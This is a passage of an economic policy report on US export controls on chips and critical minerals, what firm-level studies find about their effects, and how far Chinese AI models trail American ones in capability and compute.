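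Rhodium Group thinks a muddled outcome between the two is most likely, partly because American officials fear Chinese retaliation. If so, the threat of losing China's minerals limits American chip policy even while China keeps exporting them.

Bargaining seems to do the least harm when officials trade away a recent measure that doesn't need allies' cooperation, such as the affiliates rule. It does the most harm to controls that depend on other governments, because those governments have to answer at home for the lost sales.

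### Progress on alternatives

*Chip factories.* Congress provided about $50 billion for the American chip industry in the CHIPS Act of 2022, most of it for building factories. TSMC, one of the largest recipients, began making 4 nm chips in Arizona in late 2024. Production in the United States often costs over 25% more than in Taiwan, according to a post on SemiWiki, a chip-industry forum. The new factories reduce American dependence on Taiwan, which would limit the damage from a Chinese attack on the island or a blockade of it. They do much less to reduce dependence on China itself, because a factory in Arizona uses the same magnets and gases as one in Taiwan.

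TSMC is looking for chipmaking equipment without Chinese rare-earth magnets, according to a Tom's Hardware story listed in seldon.report's *The Undercurrent, Week 43* (2026).

*Tariffs on older chips.* The Biden administration doubled the tariff on Chinese chips to 50% from January 2025 and began investigating China's older types of chips. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative concluded that China was pursuing dominance unfairly, but set the additional tariff at zero until June 2027. The delay is probably explained by the trade truce, which was then two months old. A tariff on chips also leaves most of the problem unaddressed, because it doesn't cover the many Chinese chips that enter the country inside other products.

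In July 2025 the Defense Department became the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine. The department also guaranteed the company at least $110 a kilogram for its neodymium and praseodymium for ten years. Without a guaranteed price, Chinese producers could flood the market and bankrupt a new competitor. Low prices helped bankrupt the mine's previous owner. MP Materials is due to open its second magnet factory in 2028 and aims to make 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year, compared with the more than 200,000 tonnes China makes.

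The United States, Australia and Japan are backing an Alcoa project in Western Australia that could meet about a tenth of world demand for gallium. Korea Zinc plans to produce gallium and germanium in Tennessee, but not before 2029. In February 2026 Trump announced a stockpile of critical minerals worth about $12 billion. Of these measures, only the stockpile could help much if Beijing reimposed its bans in January 2027.

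Washington signed minerals agreements with Australia and Japan in October 2025, and in December it launched Pax Silica, a group of friendly countries that want to secure the AI supply chain. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) says the United States can't match China alone, because Chinese firms have a protected home market and vast production capacity. The economic argument for such groups is that if allied countries reserved part of their demand for non-Chinese suppliers, those suppliers could sell enough to lower their costs.

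But buying from another country doesn't always remove the dependence. Hu and Lai (2026) argue in *The New Geography of America's China Dependence* that derisking has mostly rerouted and hidden it. China's direct share of American imports has fallen sharply, but factories in Vietnam, Mexico and India still rely on Chinese parts and machinery, so the fall in direct trade is weaker evidence of derisking than it seems.

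AEI concludes that self-sufficiency in chips isn't realistic, but that approved second suppliers, mineral reserves and some new capacity could greatly reduce China's leverage. This is derisking as von der Leyen uses the term. It is much less ambitious than the White House's 2025 goal of never depending on an outside power for core components, but seems much more achievable.

### Epoch AI's model of a chip shock

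Dependence on chips looks different from dependence on minerals. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. Daniel Carey, who wrote the report, modelled two scenarios, a shock to supply from Taiwan and decoupling.

The model relies on input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. Economists use them to find chips that a company buys without knowing it. Suppose a carmaker puts $500 of chips into a car, along with $3,000 of electronic modules, and chips account for 20% of the modules' value:

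Total chip content = 500 + (3,000 × 0.20) = $1,100

The modules' suppliers also buy parts that contain chips, and so on down the chain. Economists add up all the rounds at once with an equation:

x = (I − A)⁻¹ f

Here f is what final buyers purchase from each industry, and x is everything the industries must produce to supply it. A lists how much each industry needs from the others per dollar of its output, and I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain*, an OECD paper, uses tables that separate chips from other electronics. Without that separation, a country that assembles laptops could appear to make its own processors.

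China unsurprisingly comes out as more exposed. Manufacturing is about a quarter of its economy, compared with a tenth in the United States, and China imported roughly $385 billion of chips in 2024. It exports many of those chips again in phones and servers, so Americans would share some of China's loss through shortages of finished goods.

Bloomberg Economics (2026) used a broader model and found a smaller difference between Chinese and American losses. It estimated that a war between the two countries over Taiwan would cut Chinese GDP by 11% in the first year and American GDP by 6.6%, a ratio of 1.7. The war would cost the world about $10.6 trillion. This isn't a direct check on Epoch AI's figure, because a war would do much more than interrupt chip supplies. Estimates of the American loss also vary widely. A confidential 2022 industry report, described on SemiWiki, put it at 11% if Taiwan's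 chips were cut off.

The simplest input-output models assume that companies can't substitute one input for another, so losing half the chips means losing half the cars. That may be roughly true for a few months, but it exaggerates the damage over several years. The tables behind these models also describe a past year, and AI spending has changed the chip trade quickly since 2023. Because the tables measure chips by value, they can easily understate the importance of parts like Nexperia's cheap diodes.

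A supply model also leaves out lost customers, which matter a good deal in the decoupling scenario. ITIF (2025) estimated that losing the entire Chinese market would cut American chip companies' research spending by about 24%, or $14 billion.

The 2.7 ratio doesn't measure what would happen if China stopped selling magnets. The United States can be much less exposed than China to a chip shortage and still have to make concessions over rare earths, as it did in 2025. Beijing's leverage should shrink as new magnet and gallium plants open towards the end of the decade. China will remain exposed to chip shocks as long as its own factories can't replace TSMC's.

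## What studies of companies show about trade and innovation

The harm a country suffers from losing supplies depends partly on how its companies respond. Critics of US export controls argue that Chinese companies invent replacements, while American companies lose the sales that pay for their research. Economists have tested both claims using data from thousands of companies. Their findings mostly agree on trade but conflict on innovation.

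### Comparing affected and unaffected companies

Chinese companies filed more patents nearly every year with or without export controls, so a simple before-and-after comparison would credit the controls with growth that was coming anyway. Most researchers in this field use a method called difference-in-differences instead:

Estimated effect = change among affected companies − change among unaffected companies

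Suppose companies that lose an American component file 10 patents a year before a rule and 16 a year after it, while similar companies that keep their supplies go from 8 to 11. Annual patents rose by six at the affected companies and by three at the others, so the method's estimate of the rule's effect is three extra patents a year.

This comparison is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers check whether the two groups moved together in earlier years, and they pick comparison companies of similar size, industry and patenting record. But something else may still have affected one group at the same time as the rule.

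The subtraction also removes whatever affects both groups equally. This helps to exclude the effects of a recession, but it also excludes any national response to the controls. If the Chinese government responds by funding research at affected and unaffected companies alike, the estimate omits the extra innovation.

### The 2007 rule on military uses

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, studied an older control with an unusually good comparison group. In 2006 BIS drafted a rule requiring licences for certain civilian goods going to military users in China. The draft covered 77 product codes, but after public comments BIS dropped 18 and issued the final rule for the other 59 in June 2007. The economists compared Chinese companies that had imported any of the 59 with those that had imported any of the 18 but none of the 59.

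The rule formally affected only military uses, but many American exporters stopped selling because they couldn't work out who their customers' customers were. Affected companies' imports of the controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5% relative to the comparison group. Their imports of those goods from all countries fell by 55.4%, so other foreign suppliers didn't make up the loss.

The same companies then increased their R&D spending by an estimated 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. Applications in technologies related to the controlled goods rose by 65.1%, and all other applications by 41.6%. These percentages are approximate, since a total can't grow by less than both of its parts. The economists estimated each one separately, using a mathematical transformation that lets them include companies with no patents but can distort percentages when many companies have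 none.

The study also covered 1,321 Chinese companies that supplied the controlled goods to affected importers. These suppliers' patents in related technologies rose by 361%, but that is only 0.07 extra patents per company per year, or one for every 14 companies. The tax records that identify the suppliers begin in 2014. A company that tried to make a replacement and failed might have stopped selling by then, so the sample may favour companies that succeeded.

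The 59 goods and the 18 dropped ones also aren't perfectly comparable, because BIS dropped goods partly because they had less military value or were easy to buy elsewhere. When the economists matched importers more closely on size, growth and earlier research, patents still rose, but the increase in R&D spending was no longer statistically significant. Another check, on fewer companies, supported the R&D increase but not the rise in total patents. The rise in patents related to the controlled goods held in both checks, so it is the most convincing result.

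Although the affected companies produced more patents, their sales fell by 3.4% and their capital by 5.7% relative to the comparison group. The study ends in 2013, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra research eventually made the companies more productive.

### Companies on the Entity List

*Technological Decoupling* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) found nearly the opposite for companies on the Entity List. The World Bank economists identified 182 Chinese companies on the list in an international patent database and matched them with companies not on it that had similar patent histories in the same sector. After listing, the companies' patent applications fell by 9.9% relative to the matched group, or by 14.0% when the economists gave more weight to patents that later inventors cited often.

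The whole decline came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. The others filed about as many patents as before, or more. After being listed, companies named fewer Americans and more people from advanced Asian economies, such as Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, as co-inventors. The strongest innovators in each industry lost less than the rest.

Listing also affected Chinese companies that BIS hadn't named. Patenting fell slightly at those in the same technical fields as the listed companies, but rose slightly in the fields whose inventions those fields build on. That rise resembles the increase among suppliers after 2007.

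Listing appears to have hurt companies' finances much more than their patenting. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compared 149 listed companies with unlisted ones, using accounts from 2012 to 2024. Listing reduced revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and total assets by 36% on average. It had no clear effect on the companies' ability to pay their debts, so they did not become noticeably more likely to fail.

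Those 149 companies are a small part of the 1,227 Chinese names on the list. The sample includes only companies with at least three years of accounts after their listing, so it leaves out any that collapsed quickly, which would understate the damage. The results could also overstate the damage, because a listed company can move its business to an affiliate that isn't on the list. Its own revenue would then fall even if the group as a whole sold as much as before. Albertson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't see such moves, which BIS's suspended affiliates rule was meant to stop.

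The averages also don't describe the companies that matter most for AI. The typical listed company in the sample had revenue of about 700 million yuan ($100 million) before its listing, and Huawei is more than a thousand times that size. Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021, partly because it had sold its Honor phone business, but by 2024 it had almost returned to its 2020 peak.

### Why the innovation results conflict

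The type of control probably explains much of the difference in results. An importer that lost one American component in 2007 had a reason to develop a replacement. It could still buy other American goods and work with American researchers, so it kept most of the knowledge that would help. An Entity List listing covers nearly everything American and also deters partners. The World Bank result that only companies with American co-inventors filed fewer patents fits this explanation well.

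The type of control can't be the full explanation, though. Albertson and colleagues cite four recent papers in which economists found more research or patenting after companies were added to the Entity List. These economists studied the same type of control as the World Bank team, so their choices of companies and measures must matter too.

Patents are a doubtful measure of innovation. A patent application publishes the invention, and a company under American scrutiny may prefer not to reveal what it can make. A company that has lost its foreign customers also has less reason to pay for patents abroad, and Cao and colleagues found a significant fall in international applications. Some of the apparent loss of innovation after listing may therefore reflect companies patenting less of what they invent.

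For the 2007 rule, the bias could run the other way. Chinese local governments paid companies to file patents during those years, and in 2008 the central government began taxing qualifying high-tech companies at 15% instead of 25%. Companies qualified partly on their R&D spending and intellectual property, which gave them a reason to relabel other spending as research. Liu and colleagues compared companies within the same county and year, so a local subsidy open to all companies shouldn't affect their results, but a national tax break might if electronics importers could claim it more easily than others.

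Patents that the Chinese authorities later granted also rose, so worthless filings can't explain the whole increase in applications. The increase was clearest among private companies, which makes it less likely that the state simply ordered it. But subsidies can also pay for real research at private companies, and the data don't distinguish that research from research prompted by the rule.

The World Bank's economists could follow most of the listed companies for only a few years, because those companies were added to the list in 2018 or later. Developing a replacement can take longer than that, but the short period matters less than one might expect, because the affected importers in the 2007 study were already doing more research within two years.

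A bigger difference is that the unlisted Chinese chip companies used for comparison had good reason to prepare for being listed next, and by 2019 Beijing was spending heavily on domestic technology. Listed companies could fall behind these rivals and still innovate faster than they would have without export controls.

### How much of this applies to AI chips

The 2007 rule covered ordinary electrical machinery and instruments as well as semiconductors, and it left Japanese and European companies free to sell their own versions. Today's controls also bind foreign chipmakers through the foreign direct product rule, and some of the products China can't buy, such as EUV machines, are extremely hard to make. A company that can develop a substitute for an American instrument may be unable to develop one for an EUV machine.

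Averages are also a poor guide to an industry with so few companies. Huawei, SMIC and CXMT can't be compared with a similar company that wasn't subject to the controls, because none exists. Counting their patents wouldn't measure how many of the dies on a wafer work.

The supplier effect probably works in the same direction under the US controls, because companies that lose a foreign input become customers for whoever can make it locally. The rising market share of Chinese toolmakers since 2022 is consistent with that. The size of the effect is almost certainly different, so the 41.3% increase in patenting does not provide a reliable forecast for Huawei.

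Listed companies' financial results may be somewhat more relevant, since Albertson and colleagues found that revenue fell sooner at electronics and computer companies than at companies in other industries. But none of these economists has yet measured the effect of the December 2024 control on high-bandwidth memory, which may be the tightest limit on Chinese AI chips.

### What happened to the chip trade

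*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), from the European Commission's research centre, studies the chip controls themselves. It uses monthly exports of 32 types of semiconductor product from January 2017 to August 2024. It covers the United States, the EU and five Asian economies, and four rounds of American controls between June 2020 and November 2023.

One study tested whether exports of controlled products to China changed more than exports of uncontrolled semiconductor products to China, and then whether the same gap opened up in exports to other countries. This removes the effects of a general slowdown in China and of rising worldwide demand for a product.

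| Exports to China | Estimated effect of US controls |
|---|---|
| American chips | Down 21% |
| American chipmaking equipment | No clear change |
| Other countries' chipmaking equipment | Up 66.2% |
| EU equipment alone | Up 139% |
| Japanese equipment alone | Up 65% |

The 66.2% increase was worth about $11.45 billion a year. The economists conclude that American controls unintentionally sent Chinese buyers to America's allies.

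That is partly right, but the controls failed less than the increase suggests, for two reasons. First, trade statistics put machines for older chips under the same codes as machines for advanced ones. Much of the extra equipment may have been equipment that Washington hadn't tried to stop, which would also explain why American equipment exports didn't clearly fall. Likewise, a 21% fall across all the chips in a code could include a much steeper fall in AI chips.

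Second, the method can't filter out a surge in Chinese demand specific to the controlled machines. China was building many chip factories in 2023, and its chipmakers were stockpiling lithography machines before the Dutch rules took full effect. The expectation of tighter controls caused some of that demand, but Chinese industrial policy would have caused some of it anyway, and Bonnet and colleagues can't tell how much.

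### What it cost American suppliers

American companies have reacted more broadly than the rules required. In *Securing Technological Leadership*, a New York Fed paper revised in February 2025, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) followed American suppliers whose Chinese customers BIS had put on the Entity List or on two smaller lists. They compared these suppliers with other American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry.

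The affected suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that BIS hadn't targeted. They ended 50% to 75% more of these relationships than the comparison companies did, and formed 60% to 68% fewer new ones in China. The economists think the suppliers feared that an unlisted customer would pass goods on to a listed one, or would be listed next. Drezner had warned of this kind of spread in 2023. Because of this spread, a count of listed companies understates how much trade the controls affect.

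In the three years after a listing, the suppliers gained no significant number of new customers at home or in friendly countries to replace the ones they lost. Their revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6%, though their capital investment held up. The listed Chinese companies adjusted better, signing up enough Chinese suppliers to keep their total number of suppliers about the same. However, the data don't show whether the new suppliers' products were as good.

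The paper's best-known figure is a loss of $130 billion in market value. Crosignani and colleagues compared suppliers' share prices with those predicted from general stock market movements. Within 20 days of a listing, prices were 2.5% lower than predicted, a loss of $857 million for the average supplier, which the economists multiplied by 156 suppliers. The total is a one-off estimate of what investors thought the controls would cost, not an annual loss.

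The share-price result may also reflect other bad news. BIS listed Huawei in May 2019, days after President Trump had raised tariffs on Chinese goods and Beijing had retaliated. The tariffs would also have hurt companies that sold a lot to China, and the share-price method doesn't compare them with other exporters to China. The results for revenue and jobs use that comparison, so they are more reliable.

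Basker and Kamal (2026), in *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a US Census Bureau working paper, found similar side effects from the 2014 US controls on exports to Russia. Affected American companies also exported less of other products and less to other countries, and their average payroll fell. They calculate that the share of American exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024. This growth is relevant to the claim that the controls cover only a "small yard" of technologies, although not every sale subject to controls needs a licence.

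### Whether the controls reduce American research

If American chip companies lose sales, they may spend less on the research that keeps them ahead. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* found no sign of this in 30 large chip companies from the United States and allied countries. Andreas Schumacher, who did the analysis, used their calls with investors to identify those affected by the October 2022 controls. Between the two years before the controls and the two years after, R&D spending rose by 68% at the affected companies and by 27% at the others.

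This doesn't mean that the controls encouraged research. BIS restricted certain chips because they were useful for AI, and the companies that made such chips soon boomed for the same reason. Schumacher's first explanation is the AI boom, and he also cites government subsidies, customers at the frontier of AI and the companies' large market shares. He chose the 30 companies from a September 2024 stock index, so his sample leaves out any company that had shrunk enough to drop out of the index. His figures show that affected companies could still afford much more research, but not what they would have spent with full access to China.

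The opposite case comes from ITIF's *Decoupling Risks*, the source of the $14 billion estimate for losing the whole Chinese market. ITIF also modelled smaller losses, with these first-year results:

| Share of Chinese revenue lost | Revenue lost | R&D lost | Industry jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (ITIF's Entity List case) | $8 billion | about $1 billion | over 8,000 |
| 25% | $19 billion | about $3 billion | about 20,000 |
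| 50% | $38 billion | about $7 billion | over 40,000 |
| 100% (full decoupling) | $77 billion | about $14 billion | over 80,000 |

ITIF estimated these R&D losses by assuming that companies would keep spending 17.7% of their revenue on research, as they did in 2024, so the $14 billion is 17.7% of $77 billion. ITIF calls this cautious, because companies often cut research by a larger percentage than their revenue falls. But ITIF also assumes that companies can't replace sales lost in China with sales elsewhere. When AI chips are scarce, a processor that Nvidia can't sell to Alibaba will probably go to Microsoft, and Nvidia loses much less than the full price.

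The full decoupling in ITIF's model is also far from current policy, because American companies can still sell China most types of chip. The 10% and 25% cases seem closer, and the AI boom has added much more R&D spending than they would remove. Nvidia alone raised its annual R&D spending by more than $5 billion between its 2023 and 2025 financial years.

Some evidence suggests harm to American innovation outside the AI boom. Bonnet and colleagues cite a study that found less innovation at the American suppliers of targeted products. The World Bank economists found no general decline among American companies in the affected fields, but those that had worked with Chinese inventors filed significantly fewer patents. CSIS's sample of 30 successful chip companies could easily miss such losses.

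In CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, one contributor replies to a co-author of the New York Fed paper. The contributor accepts that the controls hurt profits but thinks relative position matters more. On this view, a lost sale to Huawei does little lasting damage unless a foreign competitor makes the sale instead. That risk is greater for American toolmakers than for Nvidia, because Tokyo Electron sells machines that compete directly with American ones, while no company in an allied country makes an AI chip that could replace Nvidia's in China.

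## How far Chinese AI models trail, and how much the controls explain

On most careful measures, the best Chinese models of 2026 trail the best American ones by about four to eight months, down from over a year in the spring of 2024. The current gap is small for an industry with so much less compute, so either the controls take effect slowly or compute is only one of several things that determine how good a model is.

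### How a chip shortage can slow a developer

A developer with few chips may have to train smaller models, or train them on less text. A common approximation gives the number of arithmetic operations in a training run:

Operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × tokens of training text

DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released in April 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, according to the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Those figures imply about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, which 10,000 H100s could perform in four weeks at 40% of their rated speed. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used more than twice as many operations for GPT-4, which came out three years earlier, and about seven times as many for GPT-5, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative.

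Several Chinese companies could find 10,000 good chips for a month, but working out what to train takes many more. Developers test new designs and mixtures of data on small models first, and most of these experiments fail. They also improve finished models by having them attempt millions of problems and rewarding the good answers, which takes a lot of compute too. A company short of chips tries fewer ideas or waits longer for results. This effect is hard to see from outside because companies don't report the experiments they couldn't run.

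Developers also need chips to serve users. A developer without enough chips to meet demand has to slow the service down, raise prices or turn customers away, and it earns less money to buy more chips. Chips used to serve users are also unavailable for research.

### Measuring the gap in months

Epoch AI combines many tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch estimates how hard each test is and how sharply it separates models of similar ability, so that models given different tests can be compared on one scale. To find China's lag on a given day, Epoch takes the best Chinese score so far and calculates how long ago the best American score was last at or below that level. It counts scores within one point of each other as equal.

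Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 and scores 151.6 in Epoch AI's table. The first American model to score clearly higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released on 18 November 2025 and scores 153.5. K2.6 was therefore five months behind on its first day, and the lag grew each day until a better Chinese model appeared. The scores are imprecise, and Epoch AI's range for K2.6, 148 to 159, includes the score of the best American model at the time, about 158. Much of that uncertainty probably affects American scores in the same direction, though.

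From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months. The lag ranged from four months to 14, peaking in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4. For 2026, Epoch AI has compared open-weight models with closed ones and found an average lag of four months. This is a reasonable proxy for the national gap because nearly all the leading open-weight models are Chinese and the leading closed ones are American. A Mozilla report also put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware).

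The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation got a longer lag when it tested DeepSeek V4-Pro. CAISI (2026) ran nine benchmarks in five fields and fitted a formula that psychologists use for exams:

Chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((difficulty − capability) ÷ 400))

V4-Pro scored 800 for capability, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. At those scores, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4-Pro solves half the time. V4-Pro performed much like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

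DeepSeek's own report gives a smaller lag, putting V4-Pro three to six months behind on reasoning. CAISI calculates that the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish imply a lag of only about two months. The choice of tests explains most of the disagreement. V4-Pro was within a few points of GPT-5.5 on three mathematics competitions whose problems are public, but on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps secret, it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%.

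CAISI's figure deserves more weight than DeepSeek's, because CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results and developers can't train a model on secret questions. However, outsiders can't check those questions, and CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces the export controls.

### Why percentages make the gap look smaller

Stanford's AI Index found that in March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in user ratings. The ratings come from a public website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and the site converts the votes into chess-style ratings. If the leading model is rated about 1,500, a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, and users would prefer its answers about 56% of the time.

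The percentage lead means very little, because chess-style ratings have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would not change any predictions, but it would reduce the lead to 1.6%. The votes also measure something different from CAISI's tests. Most people ask chatbots questions that either model can answer, so voters may simply prefer a friendlier tone.

Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3%. These percentages may well be right, but scores on many tests are now close to 100%, which leaves little room for models to differ. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI measured 90% for DeepSeek's V4-Pro and 96% for GPT-5.5.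 The scores are six points apart, but V4-Pro got two and a half times as many questions wrong.

### Models released since April 2026

Zhipu, now called Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates it about level with GPT-5.2, released the previous December, which is a lag of six months. Zhipu had rated its performance between that of two Claude models from the spring of 2026, but it scored 42% on PortBench, slightly below V4-Pro.

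A month later Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes it as very near the frontier on popular benchmarks, and second only to Anthropic's Fable 5 on one test of office work. K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself reported.

The blogger scaling01 (2026) pointed out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that 24 of those 35 tested vision or work as an agent, and that none tested hacking or serious mathematics. scaling01 estimated that K3 was less than two months behind on an index by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, which gives 58% of its weight to agents and short coding tasks, and four to five months behind on a preliminary score using Epoch AI's method. On Epoch AI's hardest mathematics problems, K3 still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which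 was seven months old.

| Chinese model | Measured by | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Best at each date, 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, April 2026 | DeepSeek, on reasoning | 3 to 6 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | about 8 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | about 6 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | scaling01, on Artificial Analysis's index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | scaling01, with Epoch AI's method | 4.4 to 5.3 |

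These estimates all measure how long ago American developers reached the level that Chinese models have now. China may need longer than that to reach today's American level. On scaling01's trend lines, Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its release. Anthropic's staff had been using that model for six weeks before anyone outside the company, so comparing release dates also understates the American lead.

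Both sides have released better models since July. On *JFinBench* (2026), a test built from Japanese finance exams, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 3.5 points higher than K3, which is the same size, and an October version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash beat several models with about twice as many parameters. Scores on one finance test can't be converted into a lag in months, so the July estimates are still the best guide to the size of the gap.

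### What Chinese developers say, and which chips they use

Chinese developers often complain of a shortage of compute, and their complaints are fairly specific. In December 2025 DeepSeek's report on its V3.2 model attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to less training compute. The next month Justin Lin, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that serving customers used up most of his team's resources, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts of compute to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less.

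These people may exaggerate, since a shortage is an excuse for a weaker model. But when DeepSeek released V4, it warned that the service would have limited throughput until Huawei's Ascend 950 arrived in the second half of the year, the South China Morning Post reported. A company selling a product has little reason to advertise that it can't keep up with demand. DeepSeek also expected to cut V4-Pro's prices once Huawei made more of those chips, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic were raising prices and limiting use, the same article reported, so Chinese companies weren't the only ones short of compute.

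Most leading Chinese models have been trained on American chips. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on Nvidia H800s, which *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) treats as an example of adapting to the rules. The Financial Times reported that in 2025 the company tried to train R1's successor on Huawei's Ascend chips, ran into persistent faults and went back to Nvidia. A US official told Reuters in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, which it couldn't legally have imported, but nobody has published evidence for this.

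Zhipu, however, says it trained GLM-5 on Chinese chips. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Meituan makes the same claim for its 1.6-trillion-parameter LongCat-2.0, which performed about as well as American models from February 2026. By Epoch AI's method, GLM-5 was six months behind when it came out, no further behind than other Chinese models that winter. If both companies are telling the truth, models trained on Chinese chips can trail by no more than other Chinese models do. Tom's Hardware also reported that a Huawei-led team claims to have carried out the later stages of training for DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter models on Ascend 910C chips.

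Chinese developers have moved further towards Huawei chips for serving users. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Ascend 950s were handling substantial traffic for V4.1 Flash, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Over two hours, users sent an average of about 98,000 tokens per request and typically waited 0.28 seconds for the first word of the answer. That is fast, but *DeepSeek再开源，这次又突破了什么？* (崔, 2026) explains that DeepSeek had already processed and stored 97.2% of the input. The chips therefore had to read only about 2,800 new tokens per request.

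Zhou Hongyi, a Chinese software entrepreneur quoted in ITBear's *周鸿祎谈DeepSeek昇腾推理优化与生态建设* (2026), said that on some measures one Ascend chip managed 30% to 40% of the performance of the Nvidia system DeepSeek used for comparison. Caixin's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾平台生产级推理代码 每卡每小时收入118元* (2026) reports that DeepSeek valued each Ascend chip's output at 118 yuan (about $17) an hour at its off-peak prices. At that rate, a $20,000 chip would bring in enough revenue to cover its purchase price in about 50 days, before electricity and other costs. This estimate assumes steady demand and paying users, but it gives a rough idea of how much revenue a developer loses for every chip it can't get.

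### Revenue

The six leading Chinese developers together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic. The six include large internet companies, and the specialist AI firms are far smaller. In 2025 MiniMax had revenue of $79 million and Zhipu about $105 million, according to Fortune (2026), and MiniMax's adjusted loss was three times its revenue. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the whole generative AI industry was earning at a rate of about $175 billion a year by June 2026, most of it at OpenAI and Anthropic.

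The comparison slightly overstates Anthropic's revenue because the company counts the full price of sales made through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share. The gap is so large that this difference hardly matters.

Chinese developers' low revenue is partly a choice. DeepSeek charges $0.28 per million tokens of output for V4-Flash, and companies that publish their weights may earn little when others build on them, as the American coding company Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. Kimi's developer, Moonshot, has started to charge more, and its K3 model costs $15 per million tokens of output, no less than American models. Revenue is therefore a poor measure of ability, but it determines how many chips a developer can afford, with or without export controls.

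### Are the controls still taking effect?

Supporters of the controls have good reason to expect the effect on Chinese models to be delayed. Chinese companies could legally buy H800s until October 2023, and those chips were still useful two years later. The chip shortage should matter more as American developers move to Blackwell and its successors. On this view, the gap between American and Chinese models would start to widen in about 2025.

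The gap between US and Chinese models has so far narrowed, from 14 months in May 2024 to about five in 2026. The 14-month figure overstates the early gap because it mostly reflects one exceptional model, GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training before the first controls. CAISI's own trend lines show a fairly steady US lead of about eight months.

American developers may be holding back their strongest models for safety or legal reasons, which would hide a growing lead. scaling01 thinks this explains much of K3's apparent success. That is possible, but people who appeal to a delay can explain away any result unless they say when the delay should end. Blackwell and later chips make up most of the compute that American companies are adding in 2026 and 2027. If Chinese models are still only about five months behind at the end of 2027, their argument will be very hard to defend.

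### Doing more with less compute

Developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less compute, so one with fewer chips can reach a given level later:

Lag = halving time × log₂(compute ratio)

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute language models need to reach a fixed result halves about every eight months. OpenAI used roughly seven times as much compute for GPT-5 as DeepSeek did for V4-Pro, so at that rate DeepSeek would lag by about 22 months. CAISI measured a lag of eight months, as if the compute needed had halved about every three months.

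The compute figures are uncertain, and the one for V4-Pro leaves out the later stages of training. But there are similar cases, such as Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025. It scored about two points below xAI's Grok 4, released four months earlier, and Epoch AI's estimates imply that Moonshot used less than a hundredth of the compute xAI did.

Some of this is good engineering. When V4-Pro handles a million tokens of text, it needs 27% as much arithmetic per new token as V3.2 and a tenth of the memory for keeping track of earlier text. That helps a great deal if a company has trouble getting fast memory. The controls may have encouraged such work, although American developers also want to save compute.

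Efficiency can't offset the controls for long if everyone has it, though. DeepSeek publishes its methods, and an American company can apply them with ten times the chips. The Chinese advantage also looks modest where CAISI measured it. V4-Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. These prices depend on profit margins as well as compute, but they don't suggest that DeepSeek has found methods its rivals lack. Efficiency explains how Chinese developers can stay close on a small budget, but not why they would catch up faster than the usual rate of progress allows.

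### Learning from American models

Distillation, or training on another model's answers, could explain how quickly Chinese models follow American ones. If Chinese developers depended on it, their models would trail American releases by a few months, rarely lead, and do worst at capabilities that American companies don't make public.

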